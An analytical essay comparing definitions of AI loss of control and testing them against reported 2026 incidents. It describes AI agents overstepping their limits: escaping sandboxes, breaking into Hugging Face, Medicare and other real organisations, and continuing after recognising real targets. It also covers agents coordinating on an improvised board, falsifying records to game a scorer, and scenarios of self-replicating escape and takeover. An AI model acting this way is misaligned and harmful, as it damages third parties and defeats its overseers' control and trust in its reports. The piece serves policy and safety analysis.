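When they explain the formula, Stix and colleagues give $30 billion as the lowest cost among the plotted scenarios, but their appendix lists two scenarios at $3 billion and $6.32 billion. The cheapest is only two points above the threshold. The researchers chose the $3 billion figure themselves, because the source for that scenario gives only "billions of dollars".

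### What the prices can and cannot establish

Stix and colleagues infer that loss of control does not include today's AI incidents, because no scenario fell below the threshold. The absence of such scenarios is weak evidence about how people use the term, since most of the works they reviewed did not contain it. They also chose works that consider future progress in AI, and someone writing about the dangers of future AI has little reason to describe a small event like a deleted database in detail.

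The threshold also has less official backing than it appears to have. The Department of Homeland Security used $1 billion only for attacks on data. It used $100 million for earthquakes, floods and wildfires, and a cyberattack with physical effects qualified if it caused either $100 million in losses or a single death. If hackers cut a town's power and one patient died, the Department would have counted it as a national-level event. Under Apollo's threshold, the same harm caused by an AI system acting by itself would be a deviation unless the losses reached $1.4 billion.

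The Department refused to put a dollar value on deaths and considered it infeasible to combine different kinds of harm in a single measure. Apollo's method does both. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost may not be a perfect measure and suggest that later research could use health or wellbeing instead.

Cost is an especially poor measure of the civilisation-scale meaning. Two of the four works behind the extinction scenarios are about humanity's disempowerment. One treats extinction as the most likely form of disempowerment, and the other treats it as one route to disempowerment. The researchers assigned both the cost of extinction. But AI systems might instead keep people rich and comfortable while permanently making every important decision for them. World wealth might not fall at all, so the formula would show almost no cost, even though humanity would have lost its future in the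 sense that the worst warnings describe.

### Cheap but permanent, costly but brief

Apollo's graph has two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI system and any damaging process it has started. Apollo compares this to stopping a row of dominoes from falling further, not standing the fallen ones up again.

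However, Stix and colleagues use the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, the two axes of their graph, so every scenario lies on the diagonal and the graph cannot show a case in which the two differ. They argue that the two are nearly equivalent for these scenarios, because harm that lasts longer usually costs more. That is true of two blackouts that differ only in length, but less true when comparing different kinds of event.

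Suppose a small general-purpose model copies itself onto forgotten servers and old computers around the world. Nobody can find every copy, and any copy that remains can restore the rest. The copies do nothing except waste $2 million of electricity over the years. This loss of control is permanent, but its score on both axes is 43, far below the threshold.

Suppose an agent that runs a dam opens every gate. An engineer closes them by hand an hour later and the water drains away by evening, but the flood does $50 billion of damage. The case scores 73 on both axes, which makes it a bounded loss of control. The researchers describe events of that degree as difficult to contain, although people regained control of this one within an hour.

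The 2026 Report's recoverability test gives the opposite result in both cases, including the copies and excluding the dam. A government that used Apollo's prices to apply the Report's definition would misclassify both.

The problem also affects Apollo's own data. In the cheapest scenario, the AI runs illicit copies of itself, bribes people to approve its code changes, and empties the bank accounts of anyone who tries to stop it. This would be among the hardest events in the table to interrupt, but it scores lowest for persistence because its cost includes only the stolen money. The email scenario is misleading for a different reason, because its $6.32 billion cost covers one year. If the anxiety lasted ten years at the same annual cost, the score would rise from 66 to 73, even if no more people were affected in any year.

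### A taxonomy built around the response

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* uses the term only for cases it regards as catastrophic, and sorts them by what people could do in response. If regaining control would be impossible, there is no point in planning a response, so people have to prepare beforehand. For example, robots could be designed to stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their authorisation. This might turn an impossible case into an extremely costly one. The classification of a case therefore depends on people's preparation as well as the AI's capabilities.

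The paper divides extremely costly cases into adversarial and accidental ones. In an adversarial case, an AI system intentionally undermines human control. An accidental case comes from the way systems and institutions fit together, as when many agents interact too fast for anyone to supervise them.

For accidental cases the paper recommends circuit breakers, which act automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices collapse. If agents are buying and selling in a destructive loop, a pause breaks it. But a system that was trying to escape could adapt and try again after the reset, so adversarial cases call for escalation, in which officials authorise increasingly drastic steps and maintain each one until they have verified that the system is contained. They must also remove the threat before restoring services, or hidden copies could restart it.

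The taxonomy has its own scale, made up of three classes of response. Class 0 affects at most one data centre, Class 1 restricts infrastructure such as cloud regions and networks, and Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure such as power, which could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. As a rough rule, responders should use a class only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the response would cause. This rule is more useful in an emergency than Apollo's prices because it compares the harm with the damage done by stopping it. But responders would still need to know whether they faced an adversary, and the paper leaves detection to later work.

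It also does not consistently limit itself to catastrophes. Developers can stop a Class 0 incident without outside help, so many such incidents would not be extremely costly to bring under control. In one of the paper's examples, an agent spreads malware from a data centre and its operators then terminate it, so regaining control is easy even though the damage may be great. The taxonomy also has a category called "sub-LOC" for partial failures from which people can recover straightforwardly.

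### One graded term or two

The case for one graded term is strongest while an incident is still developing. An agent that escapes from one company may spread to a thousand within days. With a graded term, officials can raise the level as they learn more, without deciding when the incident became a different kind of event. Small failures can also reveal weaknesses that would matter in a large one. Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be early warnings, even though they do not count them as loss of control.

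Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose such a scale, from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where corrective measures no longer work and harm is widespread. Level 1 covers warning signs that appear only in research, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the incidents of summer 2026 at Level 2.

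That rating shows how much judgement a graded scale requires. The analysts found five of the scale's seven warning signs across the incidents, and Level 4 includes cases that combine three or more. If three of the signs appeared in one incident, another analyst could arguably have rated it two levels higher. The levels also combine how common the warning signs are with how much harm they do, so a higher level could mean more incidents or worse ones.

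The argument for using two terms is that small incidents do not add up to a large one. If three hundred chatbots each lied to a user, people could still switch them all off by the afternoon, and the lies would not have made that any harder. A rise in such incidents may be a reason for concern, but it does not show how close humanity is to losing its future. People also tend to drop the grade when they repeat a claim, so "a Level 2 loss of control" can easily become "a loss of control".

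Separate terms are probably better for headlines and laws. Apollo's taxonomy already has a separate term for small failures, "deviation", and the incident-management taxonomy has "sub-LOC". Investigators could still grade individual incidents, as long as they recorded harm and difficulty of recovery separately. The flooded city would then score high on harm and low on difficulty of recovery, and the forgotten copies would score the reverse. An engineer could see from the record that the dam needed a safer gate control and that there needed to be a way to find the copies.

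## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026, tested against the definitions

Four incidents in 2026 allow the definitions to be tested on real events. In each, an AI agent in training or under test went somewhere on a network that its developer had not meant it to go. The incidents differ in how much the agents had to overcome, how long they went unnoticed and how much people had done to cause them.

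### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a known flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of data called the *flag*. The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to see the most the models could do. OpenAI describes in its technical report how agents reached the internet on 8 July through a flaw in a shared service that supplied them with software. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems.

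The agents were trying to cheat. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks. They had worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them too, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

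METR's account is independent within limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators state that the report notes any redaction important to their conclusions.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about odd activity on OpenAI's network led its staff to the agents. A day later OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace some credentials that the agents had collected, and learned that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack.

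OpenAI lacked effective control for 11 days if the count runs from the internet access of 8 July to the alert. The count could also start much earlier, because agents in training had reached the internet by 26 May, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service after the agents' traffic crashed it on 4 July. This wiped the message board, but the agents had a new one by 8 July.

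OpenAI began stopping the tests shortly after it investigated the alert, and in the first hours of 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. It later rebuilt a compromised computing cluster, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model that had driven the attack. By then agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

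### The three organisations breached by Anthropic's models

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search 141,006 of its own test runs. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models had broken into the systems of three organisations during six runs, the earliest of them in April. The prompt in each run told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment.

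The three models involved behaved differently. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but it did not stop. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model then used that company's credentials to get further into its infrastructure. An unreleased research model broke into a third company's application, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

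Nobody noticed the incidents at the time, including the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July. Anthropic began its search on 23 July, halted all its cyber evaluations that day and notified the organisations on 27 July. By the time Anthropic found the incidents, about three months later for the earliest ones, the runs were over and there was no control left to regain.

### The Medicare portal and the September training run

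On 18 June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines as part of an internal evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, at around four or five in the morning of 19 June, Australian time.

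OpenAI did not discover the brief break-in until 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), and took another 30 days to tell anyone in Australia. It then emailed an address that the responsible agency, Services Australia, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. The agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and had created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records or kept any access afterwards.

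In the fourth incident, on 20 September, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent got past network restrictions, as the Press Trust of India reported that month. The restrictions failed, but OpenAI could still end the run.

### How each text classifies the four cases

The table applies the 2026 Report's definition, the EU code's definition, the Californian clause on reporting a loss of control, and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. Where an answer depends on a single word, the cell begins with that word.

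| Case | 2026 Report | EU code | California's SB 53 | Hawley-Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | *"Costly"*: probably no, since OpenAI stopped the agents quickly, though the clean-up was expensive | *"Reliably"*: probably yes, since about 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered | No, because the attack caused no known injury | Yes, because agents got round the controls meant to isolate them |
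| Anthropic's tests, from April | No, because the runs ended without anyone having to regain control | *"Direct"*: unclear, since the models pursued the assigned task but chose real targets | No, because the harm was to data and credentials | *"Intended"*: probably yes, since nobody intended real targets, though the prompt set no limits |
| Medicare portal, June | No, because the agent kept no access and nobody had to fight for control | *"Reliably"*: probably yes, since the agent answered a refusal by breaking in | No, because viewing statistics injured nobody | Yes, because the agent went beyond the research OpenAI intended |
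| Training run, September | No, because OpenAI could stop the run | *"Reliably"*: unclear, since one agent broke through but the stop worked | No, unless the agent injured someone | Yes, because the agent broke its operator's restrictions |

The Report's definition and the Californian clause probably exclude all four cases, and the Senate bill probably includes them all, so none of the three would help an official decide which incident to investigate first. The EU code's definition separates the cases, but only by using terms it doesn't define.

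The word "costly" matters most for the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports significant cost and delays to the company's research, including a pause in training its latest models. But most of that expense was for preventing another incident. Ending this one required stopping the tests and rebuilding some machines, a much smaller measure than shutting down the world's cloud providers for a week.

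There is a stronger argument that the agents were outside anyone's control for those 11 days. OpenAI could have cancelled the runs at any time but did not know that it needed to. This is Wiener's distinction between being able to stop a machine and knowing that one should. Under the Report's wording, an unused power to stop the agents probably still counts as control, so the case meets neither part of the definition.

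The word "reliably" is harder to apply. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, so even with the 700 attackers, a developer could say that its models stayed within bounds in well over nine runs out of ten. But that is a poor record for a model that can break into another company, and it would be odd to call such a model reliably directed.

Of the four cases, the Hugging Face case is the most likely to indicate a systemic risk specific to the most advanced capabilities, because the agents found and combined previously unknown flaws. Anthropic's models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, which much less capable models might also manage.

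SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developer might also apply to the Hugging Face case. METR found that agents researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale. But OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publishing its own.

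The agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. Fooling the scorer still seems to count as deceiving "the developer", because the developer uses it to find out what its model can do, though a company could argue otherwise. The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception probably would not apply, since ExploitGym tests hacking. It is less clear whether the deception materially increased *catastrophic* risk, as the clause requires. If it did, OpenAI would have had to report the incident as deception, not as a loss of control.

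### What people called the incidents

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced a "security incident". On 26 August it called the same events a "warning shot" that today's models "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". In the same post it also wrote of models becoming capable enough that they could allow for "real loss of control", which implies that the events announced in July were something less. OpenAI seems to have used both the incident-scale and the civilisation-scale meanings in one text.

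METR's title refers to a "hacking incident", and its text refers to misalignment incidents. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last. The blogger Willison (2026) used a milder phrase, "accidental attack", in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The phrase is accurate in that no person at OpenAI intended the attack, but the agents did not break into Hugging Face by accident. One agent noted in its reasoning that attacking a third party with a leaked credential was "arguably unauthorized".

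Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to "a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that surrounds the model in a test) and said that no model had deliberately tried to escape. But Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic said its models "broke out" of an isolated environment. That phrase fits OpenAI's agents, which exploited a flaw to get out, but Anthropic's models had an open connection. The AI-generated entry in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) follows the company's account and attributes the breaches to misconfigured test environments.

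Australian politicians used more colourful language. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office called the Medicare intruder "a rogue AI agent", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). His deputy, Richard Marles, said the agent had chosen to "scale the fence" but called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

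### Loss of control or misconfiguration

Anthropic's tests are the best evidence for the view that people are to blame for these incidents. The organisers of a hacking competition might tell a contestant that everything on the network is part of the game. If the contestant then attacks a machine on it that belongs to a stranger, the organisers are at fault, because the contestant did what they asked. Anthropic's models were in much the same position. Their instructions were to break in, the prompt set no limits on where to look, and the statement that there was no internet access was false. Anthropic found no sign in these runs of a model pursuing a goal of its own.

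People also contributed a great deal to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI gave its agents tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI did not run its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning on these tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that the company missed several signs that agents were getting out and failed to act on others. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, and that the instructions and software around its public products can make such attacks over 100 times less likely.

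These estimates probably overstate how well the safeguards work. OpenAI produced them after it had used what it learned from the incident to make its monitoring better at catching this kind of behaviour, so the monitoring would be expected to do well when tested on that same incident.

The argument that control was lost starts from what the agents did once the mistakes had given them the opportunity. They defeated OpenAI's attempt to isolate them, rebuilt their message board after OpenAI wiped it, and then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and carried on. One hesitated to run unauthorised code, then ran it when another agent posted "GO", as if that were permission from someone entitled to give it.

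Some other agents in the same environment read the message board, described the attack as unethical in their reasoning and declined to join. Agents also differed in Anthropic's tests, where Opus 4.7 continued after identifying a real target and the research model stopped. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from these three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison. Still, if the same kind of mistake leads one agent to attack and another to stop, the mistake alone cannot explain the attack.

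The Medicare case is the hardest to blame on a faulty test. The agent was doing research on the internet, and no one had told it to attack anything or said it was in a simulation. It was refused in a way that a human researcher would have understood. People could have done more here too, since the portal was outdated and had a security flaw, and the agent lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. But the flaw does not explain why an agent doing research would break in.

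In most of these cases both descriptions are true. Under the 2026 Report's three conditions, misconfiguration helped create the enabling environment, and the agents' readiness to cheat was the harmful propensity. None of the four legal and scientific texts excludes an event because a person made a mistake first. A company that attributes an incident to misconfiguration therefore helps explain how to prevent similar incidents, but does not show that the incident falls outside the definition.

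The label affects what the company fixes. If Anthropic had only closed the open connection, Opus 4.7 would still have tended to continue against a real target. OpenAI's sandbox would still have had flaws that a later model could find if the company had only retrained its models to give up on impossible tasks. Both companies have promised to work on both kinds of problem.

### Legal duties and the Australian response

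Anthropic's July post and OpenAI's August post cite no legal duty to report. Either company may have filed a report in California, but the public would not know, because the state keeps such reports confidential. In Australia, disclosure was entirely up to the company, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report.

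It remains unclear whether the Medicare break-in was a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law, but it reports the police as saying only that they had not investigated because nobody had formally reported a crime. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken that law. A law written for human hackers may be hard to apply when no person intended the intrusion.

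On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, without publishing the review's findings. It plans a new regulator that could evaluate models and penalise companies, and it will consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent serious misconduct by an AI system. The review recommended that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Some press reports went further and said developers would have to immediately report any model that was out of control. Legislation is due in 2027.

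Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company had informed the government of New South Wales within 48 hours of another unauthorised access. He credited new monitoring that raises an alarm when a model under test uses the internet in an unexpected way. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has counted 44 earlier cases in which agents from major developers defied their users, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases.

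The Australian recommendation refers to "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" rather than "loss of control". This wording would clearly cover the Medicare break-in, whereas the Californian clause on loss of control would cover it only if the agent had injured someone. But "misaligned behaviour" could also include a chatbot that flatters its users against its developer's wishes. Infobae points out that the government has not specified what counts as a model out of control, so the Australian rules could also end up relying on an unclear term.

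## Does loss of control require a dominant AI system?

None of the agents in the 2026 incidents could have overpowered a government. Some writers would therefore not count the incidents as loss of control, because they use the term only for AI that can overpower humanity. Under that definition, governments could watch for a few extremely powerful systems and treat everything weaker as an ordinary security problem. A broader definition may also include a fairly weak system that nobody can get rid of.

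### The argument from dominance

The argument that only a dominant system can escape control has three premises:

1. People have lost control of an AI system only if they cannot regain it at an acceptable cost.
2. They cannot regain it at an acceptable cost only if the system can defeat the best efforts humanity could make.
3. A system that can defeat those efforts has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world.

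The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

Several definitions of loss of control include something like a dominant AI system. The Gladstone Action Plan of 2024, which Stix and colleagues quote, describes a future system "so capable that it escapes all human efforts to contain its impact". In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) define loss of control as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals that conflict with humanity's collective interests. They see this as the default outcome if developers soon build *superintelligence*, AI that far surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks. *AI National Security Scenarios* refers to "loss of control to rogue superintelligence" and lists the gradual displacement of human decision-makers as a separate risk.

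*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a critique of the race to build superintelligence, starts from an assumption made by the race's supporters, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage over every other military. If that is true, losing control of it would endanger the state that built it and everyone else. This is a good argument that dominance would make a loss of control catastrophic, but it doesn't show that loss of control requires dominance, and people can lose control of weaker systems too.

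Russell (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, sets a lower threshold. He expects a "sufficiently capable machine" with a fixed objective to gather resources and defend itself against interference. A machine might be capable enough to outwit a busy system administrator but not an army. Russell's wording doesn't require the machine to be more intelligent than people, though he may have had a more powerful machine in mind, since he introduces the point with Alan Turing's prediction that machines would outstrip "our feeble powers" and take control.

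### Surviving without being powerful

Even simple software can probably be too costly to remove without being unbeatable. The Conficker worm, a program that copies itself between computers, began spreading through Windows machines in late 2008 and infected millions of them. Microsoft had already released a fix for the flaw it exploited, but copies were still running on neglected computers more than a decade later. The worm survived without defeating humanity's best efforts, because many owners never installed the update and nobody could make them. Russell cites "our lack of success in containing malware" as a reason to expect that rules for safe AI will be hard to enforce.

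Cane toads in Australia have survived for a different reason. People released them in Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane, and they have since spread across much of the north. A toad is easy to catch, but people can't find them all, and the ones they miss breed quickly.

An AI agent that could earn money and rent computers might have both advantages. It could, for example, run as fifty separate groups in different countries, each paying its bills under a different false name. Police who shut down one group would learn little about the others, and any surviving group could pay for replacements. This would take the skills of a competent engineer and a competent fraudster, but not superintelligence. However, every rented machine leaves a record, so a network large enough to do serious damage would also be easier to find.

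Bengio and colleagues write that a system could be difficult to contain if it were capable of either autonomous replication or effective self-defence. A system that copies itself well enough may not need to fight, and removing it could still be ruinous. A Vox article about the work of Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the think tank RAND, suggests that killing a rogue AI might require shutting down large parts of the internet. Most of the harm from such a shutdown would come from people's reliance on the internet rather than from the strength of the AI.

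A system can also be hard to remove because people have come to depend on it. Suppose a mediocre AI system runs a city's waterworks and keeps adding too much chlorine, but the city has scrapped the old controls. An engineer could cut the system's power in a second, with no resistance from the AI, but the city would then have no clean water for months.

In one scenario that Stix and colleagues examine, a security AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists attempts to regain control. People eventually take the systems offline, but recovery is slow. Regaining control is extremely costly even though the AI fails to keep it.

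People may also fail to use the power they have. Stix and colleagues list coordination failures among the obstacles to stopping a harmful process, along with a lack of technical knowledge or other resources. If copies of an agent were running in ten countries and nine shut theirs down, the tenth might refuse because its companies profited from the agent. Governments might also disagree about who was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, one group played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Attributing the attack correctly emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. A government that suspected a rival state would probably be slow to share information with it, even if both were victims.

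These cases show that the argument works only if "best efforts" changes meaning partway through. If it means everything humanity could do with perfect cooperation and no concern for expense, most of the systems above would lose, but removing them could still be too expensive, so the premise is false. If it means what people would actually manage to do, a system could survive because ten governments quarrelled for too long, which would hardly show that it could dominate any of them.

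### Resisting removal and ruling

An AI system that could survive everything people tried against it would not necessarily rule them. It only has to keep one working copy to survive, but to rule people it would have to get them to do what it wants, or at least stop them from doing what they want.

The case of the Conficker worm shows that one of the two abilities can exist without the other. Security companies took over or blocked many of the web addresses from which the worm was meant to collect instructions. This greatly limited what its makers could do with the infected computers, although the worm remained on them.

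The idea of *control inversion*, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* attributes to Aguirre (2025), is closer to rule by an AI. It means that the AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control it, so an AI that only hides from its engineers does not qualify.

In an intermediate case, an AI that controls a dam might threaten to flood the valley if anyone touches its servers. The engineers might leave it alone for years, and it would have real power over the people downstream. But the threat would not help it command an army on another continent.

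An AI might also be able to destroy humanity without being able to rule it. In *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans. A system that could release a sufficiently deadly virus would have that ability. It is less clear that it would have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense of complete world domination, because no humans would be left to dominate and the system might stop working when power stations failed. Whether extinction requires a dominant AI therefore depends partly on how dominance is defined.

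An escaped system that nobody can remove could eventually become dominant, because it has time to gather money and improve itself. But AI companies would also be improving their own systems, with far more computing power, so the escaped system would probably fall behind. Its best chance of becoming dominant might come if the companies paused their work for safety reasons, so even a weak escaped system could make a pause more dangerous.

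### A nuisance or a catastrophe

Someone who thinks that loss of control requires dominance can reply that persistent but weak systems are only a nuisance. Hardly anyone would say that humanity lost control of its future to the Conficker worm. If an AI only wastes electricity on forgotten servers, a government should probably pay for a clean-up and otherwise carry on as normal.

This is a reasonable point about severity, but the AI on the forgotten servers may be harmless and still be outside anyone's control.

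Most definitions don't specify how severe the harm must be. Bengio and colleagues expect severity to vary between scenarios, and the EU code sets no minimum in its definition. One exception is a statement from the 2025 International Dialogues on AI Safety in Shanghai, quoted by Stix and colleagues, which describes AI systems outside anyone's control as "posing catastrophic and existential risks". That wording would exclude the forgotten servers, but not obviously the AI at the dam if the valley were large enough.

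The defender could add a severity condition to the argument, but would then have to show that only a dominant system can cause a catastrophe. The infrastructure scenario seems to be a counterexample, since hospitals and ports slow drastically even though people eventually take the systems offline.

The claim that loss of control requires a dominant AI system is more plausible when loss of control means the permanent disempowerment of humanity. It is hard to see how AI systems could keep all important decisions from people who were still able and willing to overrule them. Loss of control in this sense therefore probably requires some kind of dominance, unless people slowly come to depend on AI without any struggle. However, the dominance need not belong to a single system.

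### What the official texts require

None of the official definitions includes dominance as a condition. The Singapore Consensus of 2025 mentions artificial general intelligence, but only as an example of an advanced system. The American state laws refer to a model evading its developer or user, who need not be a government.

The 2026 Report comes closest to requiring a dominant system, because under its recoverability test, regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues add that a system would need to prevent its deployers and others from taking countermeasures. A system that could do this against every government, whatever they were willing to spend, might well be dominant. But because "extremely costly" is enough, the agent in fifty groups could meet the definition if nobody could direct it and removing it meant shutting down much of the internet, even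 though an ordinary police force could seize any one group.

The EU code's definition of loss of control has no recoverability test, so nothing in it suggests that the AI system must be dominant. The AI Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most advanced capabilities, but a model can be among the best at programming without being able to overpower anyone.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. It explicitly allows that this can happen without the system seeking power, so an AI that was merely unpredictable would qualify. However, its review of the evidence covers only properties that would help a system seek power, such as self-preservation and autonomous replication. A finding that these properties were rare would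 therefore not show that loss of control, as the paper defines it, was rare.

### Many systems, none of them dominant

The Report's definition refers to "one or more" systems, so it can cover a group of systems that are each weak. Suppose twenty agents escape from different companies. The authorities could remove any one of them in a week, but they don't have enough staff to remove all twenty before the others replace what they have lost. Regaining control of the whole group might therefore be extremely difficult.

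Carlsmith distinguishes four ways in which AI agents could hold a decisive strategic advantage over humanity. Only a unilateral advantage involves a single dominant agent.

| Type of advantage | How humanity would lose power | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent takes over without help from other agents | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
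| Coordination | Several agents work together to take over | Rely less on AI agents to restrain other agents, and make it harder for them to coordinate |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, without working together | Blocking coordination is not enough, so this is harder to prevent |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a longer period, without working together | Notice and correct each attempt before the next |

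Preventing any one AI system from taking over alone may make it possible for several to do so together. To defend against a superintelligent hacker, a company might need a superintelligent defender, and it might need a third system to check the defender's work. All three might be able to take over together, even if none could do so while the others opposed it. Carlsmith thinks this situation will be hard to avoid but not inevitable. People could use security tools that are not agents, or prevent the agents from communicating privately.

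OpenAI's agents improvised a message board in July 2026, which suggests that preventing communication may be difficult in practice. This is only weak evidence about the three security systems, because those agents came from one developer and were working on similar tasks.

Agents that never communicate could still act at about the same time. A war might make a grab for power more likely to succeed, giving many agents a reason to try at once. One agent's attempt could also encourage others, perhaps because they expected people to tighten controls if it failed. If two agents escaped six months apart, people would have a much better chance of dealing with the first before the second became a problem than if the escapes were two days apart.

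A company that tests each of its agents separately could miss this danger. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend monitoring groups of agents after deployment, mainly to detect coordinated misuse. They also report that safety practices for systems of many agents are less mature than some of the other practices they cover.

Having many powerful systems could also make people safer. *The polarity problem*, a draft essay, compares a world with one superintelligence to a world with many, assuming that each superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned with human interests. Humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome if there is only one, but if there are many, about a tenth of them should be aligned, and people might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do.

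The comparison depends heavily on whether the systems' chances of being aligned are independent. If each of 100 systems has an independent 10% chance of being aligned, the chance that none is aligned is 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. If all 100 are copies of the same model, they will probably be aligned or misaligned together, and the chance that none is aligned is close to 90%.

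## Gradual and partial loss of control

Humanity could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it, if people handed over a little more of it each year. Writers often call such a loss "gradual" or "partial" as if the words meant the same thing.

*Partial loss* refers to the extent of the loss. People lose some of their abilities to control a system, or lose control in some domains, but keep the rest, possibly for years. *Signals in the Noise* describes an Amazon Web Services coding agent that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025 and instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The engineers had failed to direct the agent, but nothing suggests they couldn't stop it. Developers also give up some control on purpose. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes how they can let a system interpret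 requests more freely so that it carries out fewer harmful ones. For example, a model that refuses to forge a prescription gives its user slightly less control but is safer.

*Gradual loss of control over one system* happens as oversight erodes. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* observed that once an agent proves useful, its operators check its work less critically and lose track of what it has done. They end up giving it authority they never meant to transfer. An engineer might read every change her coding agent makes in January, one in ten by June and none by Christmas. The agent may be just as obedient as before, so detecting this loss requires tracking how closely the engineer reviews its work.

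*Gradual loss over institutions* is larger, because people can lose influence over an economy or a state even if somebody controls every AI system in it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues illustrate it with the Soviet Union, whose citizens gave up property and free speech to the party, and whose leadership came to maintain the system mainly for its own sake. But the Soviet state still needed people to run it, a need that AI might remove. In August 1991, a coup to save the state failed partly because troops would not attack the crowds in Moscow.

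### The argument for gradual disempowerment

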